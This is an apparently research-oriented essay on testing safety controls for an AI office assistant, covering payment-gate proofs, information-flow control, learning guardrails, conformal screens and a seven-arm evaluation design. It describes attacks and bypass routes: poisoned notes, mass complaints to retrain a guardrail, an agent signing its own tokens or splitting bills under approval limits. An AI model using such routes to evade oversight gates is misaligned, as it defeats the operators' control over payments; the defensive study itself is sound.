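Researchers disagree about what to do with agents that keep changing. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to test an agent's trajectory, the whole course of its behaviour as it learns, instead of its behaviour at release. Before launch, evaluators would run copies of the agent through long simulated histories, some with ordinary users and some with attackers, and estimate how often its behaviour becomes unacceptable. After launch, monitors would try to forecast how each agent's behaviour will change. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider a full retest after every change infeasible when changes are frequent and differ between users. They also warn that current monitors are set up on the released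 version, so a monitor, like the test, can go out of date as the agent changes.

MemoryDojo is a small example of such an evaluation. The drawback is that a whole history counts as only one trial. By the rule of three, the operator would need 300 simulated histories without a failure to put a 1% upper bound on the share that go wrong. If the firm gets 200 emails a day and each history covers six months, or about 130 working days, those histories would contain about 7.8 million emails. Somebody would also have to invent the emails, which brings back all the problems of synthetic streams.

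The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes a related argument about models whose parameters change in use. If a model learns from satisfied users, and most people who argue with a refusal have a legitimate reason, it may gradually learn to refuse less, without any attack. The article suggests limiting how far a model may drift before it is evaluated again, logging what it has learned, keeping fixed safety components separate from those that learn, and making certification continuous. According to the article, none of these measures is fully developed, and frequent testing might teach a model to pass tests. It also says this kind of learning hasn't reached frontier models at scale and may be a long way off.

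The article sets memory aside as a lesser problem because an operator can delete a harmful document but can't reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's parameters. This distinction is correct, but the copies in MemoryDojo show that deletion is harder than the article suggests.

A different approach is to let the governance layer learn as well. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, describe a guardrail that improves from users' reports of its mistakes. They argue that acceptable behaviour depends on local rules and shifting expectations that nobody can fully write down in advance. LiSA leaves the underlying model alone and turns reports into written rules, which the guardrail consults in similar cases. It uses a general rule only when enough evidence supports it. If s reports support a rule and none contradict it, and LiSA uses the lower 5% limit as its measure of confidence,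 the confidence is

$$0.05^{1/(s+1)}$$

which is 22% after one report and 87% after twenty. (This is the zero-failures calculation again, with one extra trial.) Where similar cases have different correct answers, LiSA also writes narrower rules, and these don't have to pass the confidence check.

Kim and colleagues simulated a period of use on three sets of cases and scored the guardrail by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed harms and needless refusals. The fixed guardrail scored 0.818 and LiSA scored 0.962. When they randomly reversed 20% of the reports, LiSA still scored 0.917, compared with 0.854 without the confidence check. These results strongly suggest that a guardrail can learn from imperfect feedback. They are weaker evidence that it can adapt to changing expectations, because the correct answers stayed the same throughout the simulation. LiSA might be slow to drop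 a rule with a long record of support after the firm changes its policy.

Learning from reports also gives attackers a new way to manipulate the guardrail, and random reporting errors are a poor test of that risk. In the simulation, users reported only the guardrail's mistakes. There were only two possible answers, so a reversed report just confirmed the mistake. Nobody complained about a correct decision, as an attacker would after the guardrail blocked a fraudulent invoice. Twenty such complaints, all in agreement, would count as strong evidence. Allowing only staff to report mistakes would help, but an attacker could send a series of harmless messages that resemble the planned attack. If the guardrail blocks them, staff will honestly report the errors, and the guardrail will learn to let such messages through.

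Freezing the agent avoids these problems but also prevents it from learning. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much learning can help. Its system keeps an agent's tools and basic rules fixed but updates its memory and a map of its procedures after each task. On simulated customer service, GPT-5.2 completed 57.4% of tasks without the system and 83.1% with it. The best competing method reached 73.0%. But learning doesn't always help. ReasoningBank, which also stores lessons from earlier tasks, scored 52.5%, below the 55.5% of a simple agent that stored none. Du and colleagues measured only task success. Their system also depends on an evaluator to judge every completed task, and a small firm wouldn't have one.

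It is also hard to freeze an agent completely. The vendor may change which model version a name refers to, and several of the model names in Gamage's study didn't specify a fixed version. A frozen model can still stop following a prohibition during a long session, so the operator would have to limit session length too. Even if the agent is frozen, new kinds of fraud can appear and the approval limit can change.

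A partial freeze seems most practical for the office assistant. The assistant could keep learning how staff like their emails written, but only a person could change the payment gate, the approval limit or suppliers' bank details. Notes that affect payments could expire after a month unless someone renews them. These restrictions would protect property A from the assistant's own updates, but a poisoned note could still lead the assistant to pay a false £400 invoice, because that requires no new tool or rule change.

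## Properties that hold for every input, and what they assume

An attacker can't get an unapproved £5,000 payment past the payment gate by rewording an email, poisoning a note or using a long session. This is the strongest case for saying some governance properties hold in live use. If the operator can prove property A for every possible stream, the proof covers the live stream too, without any of the transfer argument's four premises.

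### A proof for the payment gate

The proof needs a design with only one path to the bank. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes such a design in Antahkarana, an open runtime for agents that can revise their own policies. A component called the control ring checks each proposed action and, if it allows the action, issues a token, a signed, single-use permit for that action. The software that carries out actions accepts only those with a matching, unexpired token.

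The office assistant could follow three rules of this kind for payments above £1,000:

1. The payment function pays only if it receives a valid, unused token naming the same payee, account and amount. It then cancels the token.
2. Only the gate can create a valid token, because only the gate has the signing key.
3. The gate creates a token only if it finds an unused approval for that payee, account and amount. It then marks the approval as used.

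It follows that every unused token always has its own matching approval. This is true at launch, when there are no tokens. Now consider the next event, whatever it is. An email, a note or a proposal from the model can't create a token, by rule 2. The gate can create one, but only by using up an approval, and a payment removes one. So the claim is still true after the next event, and the same reasoning extends it to any number of events. Since a large payment always uses a token,

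$$\forall \sigma\;\forall j:\;\; \mathrm{pay}(p) \text{ at step } j \text{ of } \sigma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i<j:\;\; \mathrm{approve}(p) \text{ at step } i \text{ of } \sigma$$

where σ is any stream and p is a large payment with its payee, account and amount.

The argument does not depend on what an email contains or why the model proposed a payment, so it holds even if the attacker knows all the code and sends a billion messages. The rules guarantee slightly more than property A, because they also stop one approval of £1,400 from releasing the same payment twice, which property A as worded would allow.

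A similar design helps with property D. In Soni's runtime, the system proposes changes to its own policy in a format that can express only policy rules, such as thresholds and blocked categories, and cannot refer to the code that judges the proposals. A change that makes the policy stricter can take effect automatically once it passes the tests, but a change that loosens it needs a person's approval. The office assistant could lower its approval limit to £500 by itself but could not raise it to £5,000 without that approval. The design removes the danger that an accepted change rewrites the payment gate, but it doesn't keep the assistant useful, since enough tightening would stop every payment.

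### Testing the assumptions

The proof's assumptions are about the system and the people who run it, not the incoming mail. It assumes that every payment goes through the check, the policy matches what the operator meant, labels and approvals are genuine, the gate uses current records, and the code behaves like the design in the proof.

The first assumption fails if the assistant can use a web browser in which the bookkeeper is logged in to the bank, because a payment made there never reaches the gate. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for an operating system for agents, describes two less obvious routes around the gate. Governance software often runs in the same process as the agent, so code that the agent runs may be able to interfere with it. And a check on the parameters of a tool call doesn't control what the tool does next, such as starting another program. If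 the signing key is in the shared process, the assistant might sign its own tokens. The operator can prevent much of this by giving only the payment function the bank credentials and running it separately from the assistant.

A proof takes the policy as the definition of correct behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the policy is a good one. The assistant that splits a £1,400 bill into two £700 payments satisfies property A. A weekly limit on payments to each supplier would catch this, and the operator could prove that the limit holds in the same way, but only once someone has thought of adding it. "Matching" can also be defined wrongly. If the gate compares the numbers and ignores the currency, an approval for 1,400 dollars will release 1,400 pounds.

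Approvals are probably the weakest point for a small firm. The gate can verify that an approval came from the manager's account, but a thief may have the password, or the manager may approve a convincing false invoice. A strong gate therefore gives attackers a reason to target the manager instead. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that frequent confirmation requests can tire people out and expose them to manipulation.

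Labels have the same weakness. The system in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) treats data as untrusted by default, but lets a tool's developer mark its results as trusted if they can vouch for them, as with a verified database. The firm's supplier records might well get that label. If the assistant updates those records from incoming email, an attacker who sends "our new bank details" gets his account number marked as trusted.

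Stale approvals are a problem here too, as they are in the simulators of Shraga and colleagues. If the gate issues a token at noon and the manager withdraws the approval at three, the token still works at five unless the payment function rechecks the approval.

### Whether the code matches the proof

Soni checked the single-gate rule with a program that listed all 291 states a small model of the runtime can reach. The program found no state in which an action had happened without its token. It also confirmed that a token works only once and that an agent stops when its supervisor tells it to. Soni then gave the program deliberately broken models to show that it could detect a failure, and it found the bypass in four steps.

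The single gate is one of six standing rules that every release of the runtime must preserve. Soni's summary table also lists two of the others as holding over the 291 states: the system may only tighten its own policy, and it logs every decision. But the detailed account of the check covers only the single gate, single-use tokens and the supervisor's power to stop an agent. Because the check covers only the small model, it would not detect a flaw that appears only with more agents or tokens than the model contains. The event-by-event argument for the payment gate has no such limit, and Soni plans to add an argument of that kind. The model also leaves out the component that scores each proposal's risk, so the check does not test the quality of those scores.

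To test whether the code behaves like the model, Soni replays recorded traces from the code through the model, and the test fails if the model rejects one. The model accepted a million legal traces and rejected a hand-made bypass. Although the check covers every state of the model, those million traces were synthetic, so part of the evidence that the code behaves like the model comes from a frozen stream. Monitors in the live system help, but they only sample events. Soni also acknowledges that all the results are self-graded.

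Mistakes in real gates are common enough to take seriously. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) prove in *Bounded Loops* that no step of an agent's work in their system can count as finished without a verdict from an independent gate. They note that the verdict may still be wrong. When they examined their own catalogue of gates, they found 47 defective ones in code that had already shipped and passed review.

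They describe two ways a strict-looking check can let anything through, and the payment gate could have both flaws. A vacuous check passes when the thing it should examine is missing. If the gate blocks a payment only when it finds an approval for a different amount, deleting all the approvals releases every payment. A self-attesting check gets its answer from the party it is checking, as when the gate reads an "approved" field that the assistant filled in.

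Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the gates and tested them on 209 pieces of work they had deliberately damaged, and the gates wrongly accepted none. When the researchers damaged work in a new way without changing the gates, the gates wrongly accepted 23.3% of it, because the repairs had overfitted the test set.

For the payment gate, the operator's best protection is to keep the code short. Someone who didn't write it can read a comparison of three fields in an afternoon, and can test it with a missing approval, an already used approval and an approval for the wrong account.

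### Tracking where information came from

The payment gate doesn't help with property C or stop a false invoice for £400. Information-flow control covers more of these cases. It labels each piece of data with its source or who may see it, and checks the labels before each action.

One such design, CaMeL (2025), stopped every attack on GPT-4o-mini in AutoDojo. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay Acme's latest invoice.

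1. A "privileged" model reads the request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and pay.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the invoice and returns the amount and account number. It has no power to change the program.
3. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks those records against a policy for that tool. The policy for payments might require the account number to come from the firm's own supplier records.

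If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the salary file, nothing happens, because the privileged model never reads the invoice and the program has no such step. But if the invoice contains a false account number, the program would run as written and pay the attacker, unless the policy in step 4 forbids the payment. Girrens and Wang identify this as a limit of CaMeL, because its guarantees depend on someone having written a correct and complete policy for each tool.

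The other drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL cut the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed by more than half. Girrens and Wang report a similar loss for their system, SPA, which extends the approach to information that an agent stores between requests. With SPA's flow checks on, attacks succeeded in none of the AgentDojo cases and in 0.2% of cases in a version with several linked requests. But the checks also stopped much legitimate work. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 53.0% of tasks without them and 29.0% with them. On the linked-request version, its completion rate was 62.5% without the checks and 35.3% with them.

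The main reason is that the checks reject any plan in which untrusted information feeds into a more sensitive action, even though many legitimate tasks require such plans. For example, the assistant can't pay an invoice without using an amount the supplier wrote.

Designers disagree about how much to reveal after a rejection. SPA doesn't tell the planning model why its plan failed, so that the model can't keep revising an unsafe plan until the checks accept it. *APPA* (2026) instead returns a list of permitted ways forward, such as getting authority for that one call or handling the untrusted text in isolation. This should leave fewer tasks unfinished, but a person who grants the authority can be fooled like any other approver.

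FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, tries to lose fewer tasks by restricting the agent only when necessary. It combines labels cautiously. If the owner and manager may read the salary file, and the owner, manager and bookkeeper may read the supplier list, then a text based on both has the readers

$$\{\text{owner, manager}\} \cap \{\text{owner, manager, bookkeeper}\} = \{\text{owner, manager}\}$$

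and any text partly based on an untrusted source is untrusted.

On its own, this rule would stop the assistant from doing much after it had read one untrusted email. FIDES therefore stores such data in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. If the plan depends on the contents, a separate model can read them and return an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer limits an attacker who controls the email to influencing one bit, although that is enough to do harm if the question is whether an invoice is genuine. With its policies on, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo, and with GPT-4o it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with policies enforced.

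FIDES partly satisfies property C. If the planning model reads the salary file and then drafts an offer of £450 a day to a contractor, the offer inherits the file's label and can't be sent to an outsider, even though it contains none of the file's text.

Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of steps, changing the confidential data doesn't change what outsiders receive. But the data may still affect which steps the agent takes. Suppose the assistant sends contractors a public rate card only when a confidential budget has money left. Contractors who receive the card can infer that money is left, and explicit secrecy allows this. Non-interference, a stronger property that compares whole runs, would rule it out. Costa and colleagues consider non-interference too restrictive, because enforcing it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action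 after the agent has read something confidential. Their proof also doesn't cover side channels such as timing.

Untrusted data can get through in the same way. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a tool if an email mentions "urgent". The email determines whether the tool runs, although none of its text appears in the tool call.

### Where the guarantee stops

*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) presents a screen for plans to edit human genomes. The screen discards all free text and bases its verdict on structured fields, such as the location and type of the edit, so rewriting the text around a plan can't change the verdict. When two language models did the same job, prompt injection changed a blocking verdict to "allow" in 16 of 24 trials.

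The researchers make no such claim for the whole path from a user's request to a DNA order, which "was not tested". Another program has to turn the request into structured fields, and if an attacker corrupts that step, the screen returns a correct verdict on the wrong plan. The payment gate has the same weakness when the assistant copies a false account number into a proposal and the manager approves it. The released version of BioFirewall also keeps its signing key in the same process as the screen, and the researchers say a real deployment would have to store the key elsewhere.

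The screen's rate of wrong refusals is estimated from test plans. The screen refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1.03% on that rate if the plans are independent. But the plans came from three templates, and 280 of them came from one. Counting each template as one trial raises the bound to 63.2%. The claim about free text doesn't depend on the number of templates, because it follows from the screen's design.

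*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) compares properties enforced by code with properties left to the model in a single system. A language model writes database queries to answer business questions, and code rejects any query that omits a required filter or reaches rows the user may not see. The model itself has to recognise when a question uses an undefined business measure or needs clarification. Pillai tested four models on real US vehicle-safety data, with 40 standard and 40 adversarial questions, and ran each set three times per model.

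| Model | Filter or access violations, both sets | Invented measures, standard | Invented measures, adversarial | Correctly declined or asked, standard | Correctly declined or asked, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 7.5% | 100% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 100% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 4% | 83% | 71% |

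The enforced properties didn't change between the two sets, but every model's judgement got worse on the adversarial set. In all three runs, Opus made up a formula for year-over-year change when it should have declined. Enforcement also didn't make a weak model accurate. Llama had no access violations but got only 25% of the adversarial answers right.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because Pillai scored the queries with the same checks that GROUND uses to reject them. A bad query that got past the checks would have counted as compliant, and Pillai concedes that the checks may miss violations in adversarial queries. The adversarial questions were also fixed in advance. The version without enforcement broke the access rule on 33% of the standard questions, but it wasn't given the rule, so we don't know how often a model would break the rule if it were in the prompt but no code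 enforced it.

### A guarantee about averages

No short rule defines a malicious email, so the operator can't prove property B the way it proved property A. However, *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) shows that adjusting a predictor's caution after every outcome gives a statistical guarantee that holds for any sequence of inputs.

Suppose the screen gives each email a set of plausible labels: harmless, malicious or both. If the set contains both, a person reads the email. An error means that the correct label is missing from the set. A number α_t, the level, controls how readily the screen leaves a label out. After each email, the level changes by

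$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

where α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With a 5% target and a step of 0.01, an error lowers the level by 0.0095 and makes the screen more cautious. A correct set raises the level by 0.0005.

Gibbs and Candès prove that after T emails

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \;\le\; \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

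For 10,000 emails and a starting level of 0.05, the right-hand side is

$$\frac{0.95 + 0.01}{10{,}000 \times 0.01} = 0.0096$$

so the screen makes between 404 and 596 errors.

The proof is short. If the level falls below 0, the set includes every label, so an error is impossible and the level rises. If the level goes above 1, the set is empty, so an error is certain and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates gives

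$$\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1 = \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

The left side is bounded, so the average gap between the errors and the target must shrink as T grows. This does not depend on the emails, so it holds even if an attacker chooses each email after seeing the previous decision.

The guarantee is also weak. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) stresses that it applies only on average over the stream. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 emails are malicious and arrive at regular intervals. The screen could clear all 300 as harmless, make 200 errors on ordinary mail, and still meet its 5% error target exactly. An attacker could also exploit the update rule by sending many easy messages to make the screen less cautious before he sends the malicious one. This works because 19 correctly handled messages raise the level by as much as one error lowers it.

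The operator could keep a separate level for malicious messages, with a target of 1%. But after 300 of them, with the same step size, the bound would be

$$\frac{0.99+0.01}{300 \times 0.01} \approx 0.33$$

or 33 percentage points. A larger step tightens the bound but makes the screen swing between flagging almost everything and almost nothing. Guarantees for short periods need further assumptions. The original result of this kind required, among other things, a known rate of change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes that requirement, but still needs a smoothness condition to bound the error rate over a short period.

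The method also needs the correct answer after every round. Gibbs and Candès tested it on share-price volatility, where later prices reveal the answer, and it stayed close to its target through the 2008 financial crisis. A firm finds out quickly when the screen stops a real customer's email, but it may never find out about a malicious email that got through. If the operator records such misses as correct decisions, each one raises the level and makes the screen more permissive. The bound then applies only to the errors somebody noticed. A person could instead check a random sample of 20 emails a day and update the level only on those, but 10,000 rounds would then take 500 days.

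## A test that separates robust governance from a fit to fixed inputs

The payment gate has a proof, but the message screen, the handling of confidential records and the assistant's long-run usefulness all depend on assumptions about the world that the operator can only check by testing. Experiments so far have each relaxed one or two of those assumptions, usually on different systems. The design proposed below combines existing methods to test all the assumptions in turn on a single governance layer. Others have used these methods separately, but the combination is untested.

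### Seven arms

Before the first run, the operator writes down the properties, the exact rule for counting a violation of each, and the result that counts as a pass. The operator also locks the version of the layer, the model, the rules and the assistant's starting notes until every arm has finished. If a failure leads to a repair, the repaired layer has to start again on a fresh stream, because the engineer has now seen the old one.

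| Arm | What is new | What a drop suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original frozen stream | Nothing | The layer fails the test it was built for | A scoring error |
| Fresh stream, same source | New events that nobody on the team has opened | The layer fits accidents of the original stream | Chance |
| Later real logs | Recorded mail and payments | The invented inputs didn't resemble real ones | The inputs or the correct decisions have changed |
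| Closed loop, no attacker | A live model and simulated people respond to decisions | Reactions matter | The simulator differs from real mail, and a live model proposes different actions |
| Closed loop, fixed attacks | Attack texts written in advance | The layer is weak against known attacks | These attacks are harder than those in the streams |
| Closed loop, adaptive attacker | The attacker revises each text after seeing the response, up to a stated budget | Inputs chosen against the system defeat it | The attacker simply had more tries |
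| Limited live operation | Real senders, staff and bank | The simulator left something out | Time has passed, or the traffic is a different mix |

Three of these confusions have partial remedies. For the closed loop, the operator can run the simulator with the layer only observing, record what the agent proposes, and replay those proposals through the layer. The operator then runs the simulator again with the layer enforcing its decisions. The model and the simulated senders are the same both times, so a consistent difference over many runs comes from how they respond to the layer's decisions. For the adaptive arm, the operator adds a blind attacker who gets the same number of tries but never sees a response. If both attackers start with the same skill and information, any gap between them is due to learning from the responses.

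The real logs are harder to interpret. A new firm has no real mail from when it wrote its test stream, so its real logs differ from that stream in both realism and date. Scoring the logs month by month helps a little in separating the two effects. A miss rate that is high from the first month suggests that the invented messages were unrealistic, whereas one that climbs steadily suggests that the mail is changing.

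The live arm starts small. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, compares field tests of AI with drug trials, which begin under tight control and expand gradually. The operator could let the layer observe for a month while staff make every decision. The layer could then act on a random 5% of traffic, taking only actions that a person can reverse, while it continues to observe the other 95%. Both groups of emails arrive during the same weeks, so the passage of time can't explain a difference between them.

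Not every arm can test every property. Testing property C requires a live model and pairs of runs that differ only in the salary file. Testing property D, in the broad sense the operator cares about, requires simulated histories in which the assistant updates its notes for months. The arm without an attacker can show how many harmless emails the screen stops, but not how many malicious ones it misses.

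### Control layers and the cost of refusing

Even a carefully planned experiment may fail to distinguish a robust layer from a fitted one, for example because the fresh stream is nearly identical to the original. The operator can check for this by running two extra layers through the same arms, choosing layers whose results it can predict.

One control memorises the original stream by storing every event with its correct decision. It repeats that decision when the event recurs and allows everything else. It should score perfectly on the original stream and let nearly every attack through on the fresh one. If it does well on the fresh stream, the two streams overlap too much. A stronger version gives each new message the decision stored for the most similar old message. If the generator uses only ten templates, this version will probably pass the fresh stream as well and fail only on real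 logs. The fresh stream would then be poor evidence that any other layer generalises.

The memorising layer has to allow events it doesn't recognise. If it blocked them, it would have no violations in any later arm and would rank first in a table that reported only violations.

Spivey and Huang (2026), in *BeTaL-GBI*, describe a real case of this. Their layer decides whether a model's proposed changes to medical records may proceed. In an early experiment, a small Qwen model produced 768 outputs, and the layer rejected all of them, 369 because it could not safely parse them and 399 because they had the wrong structure. No harmful change got through, but no useful one did either. Spivey and Huang now report two numbers,

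$$\text{admission rate} = \frac{N_{\text{admitted}}}{N}, \qquad \text{task performance} = \frac{N_{\text{verified}}}{N_{\text{admitted}}}$$

and treat task performance as undefined if the layer admits fewer than 5% of cases.

Admitting more outputs isn't enough by itself. When Spivey and Huang added a program that repaired the format of bad outputs, the admission rate in a simulated version of the early experiment rose from 0% to 46%, but none of the admitted outputs was correct. The operator should therefore count finished tasks as well as released actions. It should also count the harmless work that a refusal holds up. In another of their tests, all 112 pieces of work that were fit to proceed went ahead when the layer held back only the bad records, but none did when it froze every record of the same general type.

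The definition of a wrongful block also needs to be fixed in advance. A later version of their layer caught all 116 contradictions planted in a synthetic set and refused none of 99 clean records. With a broader definition of "clean", it refused 5 of 117, or 4.3%, just above their 4% target. They report both figures. The result also depended on a strictness setting. At one step above the chosen value, the layer refused 18% of the clean records. These later tests did not involve a language model.

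The other control is the payment gate's deterministic rule, which should produce no violations of property A in any arm. If an unapproved payment goes through, there is a bug in the gate, a route around it or an error in the scoring, and the operator needs to know which before trusting the other results. The operator can also remove one check from the gate and confirm that the test detects the change. Spivey and Huang did this with two weakened policies, and both failed on the cases that the missing checks were meant to catch.

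No such rule exists for malicious mail, so the test can't use a perfect screen as a control. In the simulated arms, however, the operator can use a dummy screen that reads the right answers from the generator's records. If the dummy scores below 100%, the scoring program is wrong.

### How many trials

The number of trials depends on the claim. By the rule of three, putting a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on a failure rate takes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Comparing two arms takes fewer if the difference is large. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% miss rate from a 5% one, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each arm needs about

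$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[\,0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.95\,\right]}{(0.05-0.01)^2} \approx 280$$

malicious messages. Six comparisons between neighbouring arms offer six opportunities for a false alarm. Dividing the 5% risk among them raises the requirement to about 430 per arm. A comparison that finds no clear drop isn't evidence that there was none, so the operator should also report the largest drop that the data allow.

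These numbers assume independent trials, and attempts on the same scenario usually aren't independent. If each scenario gets m attempts and ρ is the correlation between them, n attempts are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten attempts per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, 3,000 attempts are worth about 810, and the upper bound after a clean run is 0.37% instead of 0.1%.

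A mixed model handles this more carefully. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend such models for AI benchmarks because they separate the difficulty of individual test items from other sources of variation. For the office assistant, the model could be

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_{\text{arm}} + u_i$$

where p_ij is the chance that attempt j on scenario i succeeds, β is the general level in that arm, and u_i is how vulnerable the scenario is. NIST illustrates the approach with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and says it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

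Repeated attacks suggest how strong clustering can be. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that repeating attacks in the US government's tests raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, two attempts would raise the rate to 82%. So unless there were only one or two repeats, attacks must have failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded right away in others.

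For the adaptive arm, a single average hides too much. The operator should report a curve,

$$F(b) = \frac{\text{goals the attacker reached within } b \text{ tries}}{\text{goals attempted}}$$

so that a reader can see whether an attack takes three tries or three hundred. Two layers with the same success rate after 200 tries can differ greatly after five, and that difference matters if the layer blocks a sender after five suspicious messages.

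Live monitoring raises another problem, because it has no planned end. Suppose the operator calculates an ordinary 95% interval every evening and acts the first time it excludes the target rate. Each evening is another chance for a false alarm, and over an unlimited period one becomes practically certain. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true rate. One simple version keeps each rate p for which

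$$(n+1)\binom{n}{s}\,p^s(1-p)^{n-s} > 0.05$$

where s is the number of failures in n trials.

A gambling example shows why it works. A gambler starts with £1 and bets at fair odds that the true rate is not p. After n trials, he has one over the left-hand side in pounds. If the rate really is p, the game is fair, and his chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. That limit covers the whole game, so it holds however often anyone checks the results.

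The drawback is a wider interval. After 3,000 clean trials the upper limit is 0.37%, and getting it below 0.1% takes about 12,400 clean trials. The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant. Other versions track the average of a changing rate, but an average over two years can hide a bad month, so the operator might also start a new sequence each quarter.

### Cases that test what they should

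Property-based testing searches for violations of a stated rule without requiring the tester to write each case by hand. The tester states an invariant, such as "no large payment leaves without a matching approval", and a program generates random sequences of events and checks the invariant after each. When the program finds a violation, it deletes events one by one for as long as the violation remains, to leave a short example that an engineer can read.

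The hypothetical gate described earlier fails only when a manager approves a payment, withdraws the approval and then approves a different amount. If a generator builds each sequence by picking 20 events at random from six kinds and five suppliers, the chance that a sequence contains those three steps in order, followed by a proposal for the original amount, all for the same supplier, is about 2%. The pattern would appear in nearly 200 of 10,000 such sequences, while the operator's single stream of 10,000 events might not contain it once.

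Khan (2026), in *Proof-Gated Publication*, used a related method to test a gate for business data. The invariant is that new data becomes visible only if a cryptographic check confirms that the stored rows match the intended ones. Khan injected 8,000 faults into tables of up to a million rows, and the gate caught all of them without blocking any correct data. This is good evidence for a rule that a program can check exactly, but a similar test of the message screen would be much weaker evidence because the program that generates the attacks would also have to produce ones that resemble future attacks.

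With a live agent, a planned test case may never occur. Suppose the operator wants to test what happens when a manager withdraws an approval after the gate has accepted it but before the payment goes out. A script makes the manager withdraw the approval at 2 p.m., but the agent pays at 1:50, or asks the supplier a question and never reaches the payment step. Either way, the test records no violation and appears to pass.

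Driving researchers have the same problem. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Rong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car turning left across traffic. If the car approaches more cautiously than the script assumes, the oncoming vehicle has already passed and the dangerous moment never occurs. The paper's program monitors the simulation and changes the speed, route or role of the other vehicles so that the encounter still happens. It checks whether the intended situation arose before evaluating how the car responded.

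The researchers compared four methods on six kinds of scenario with two simple driving programs. On average across the scenarios, conventional scripts produced the intended situation in 1.7 of 3 cases, and the researchers' own method did so in all 3. The comparison is small, and the researchers were testing their own method, but a test that creates the intended danger only about half the time is clearly poor.

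For the office assistant, the test program could wait until the gate accepts the approval and then have the manager withdraw it immediately. The operator would report how often this happened and how often the layer failed when it did. Multiplying the two gives the failure rate for that simulator, but not for live use, because the program makes a rare coincidence common.

Live failures should also become test cases. The layer needs to save what it received, including the order and time of each event, the relevant records and the version of the rules. Spivey and Huang's system saves a receipt for each decision, and replaying the receipts reproduced all 14 decisions they tried. Engineers can replay a saved failure to check that a repair works and that the bug doesn't return. As with any replay, though, the later events stop being reliable once the repaired layer makes a different decision. The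 operator should also keep these cases apart from the fresh stream, because engineers will have studied them.

### The office assistant in the seven arms

Suppose the operator runs the whole experiment, perhaps with help from the software vendor. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Arm | Malicious messages missed | Harmless emails stopped | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
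| Original frozen stream | 0 of 300 | 2% | No live agent |
| Fresh stream | 9 of 450 (2%) | 2% | No live agent |
| Later real logs | 12 of 150 (8%) | 6% | No live agent |
| Closed loop, no attacker | No attacks | 6% | 81% |
| Closed loop, fixed attacks | 38 of 480 (8%) | 6% | 79% |
| Closed loop, adaptive attacker | Counted by goal (see below) | 7% | 74% |
| Limited live operation | 0 of 18 known | 5% | 83% |

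Property B fails as soon as the screen runs on a fresh stream. If the screen's miss rate were the same on both streams, there would be about a 1% chance of all nine misses falling in the fresh one. The property probably fails because the engineer tuned the screen on the original 300 messages. The memorising control misses 96% of attacks on the fresh stream, so that stream is different enough to reveal a fit to the original messages.

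The miss rate rises again on real logs, to 8% in each of the three months. The steady rate suggests that the rise came from the invented attacks being too easy rather than from attacks changing over time. However, with only 50 known attacks a month, the operator couldn't detect a moderate trend.

In the closed loop without an attacker, the payment gate releases no large payment without approval. But in 7 of 450 tasks, the agent splits a held bill into smaller payments. This splitting never happens when the layer only observes, and replaying the recorded proposals wouldn't have revealed it. Enforcement also lowers the agent's task completion rate to 81%, from 90% when the layer only observes.

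The attack arms use 60 goals, such as getting the assistant to pay a false £400 invoice. Each goal is tried with either eight fixed texts or up to 200 adaptive attempts.

| Attacker | Goals reached |
|---|---|
| Eight fixed texts | 5 of 60 (8%) |
| 200 blind tries | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Adaptive, after 10 tries | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Adaptive, after 50 tries | 27 of 60 (45%) |
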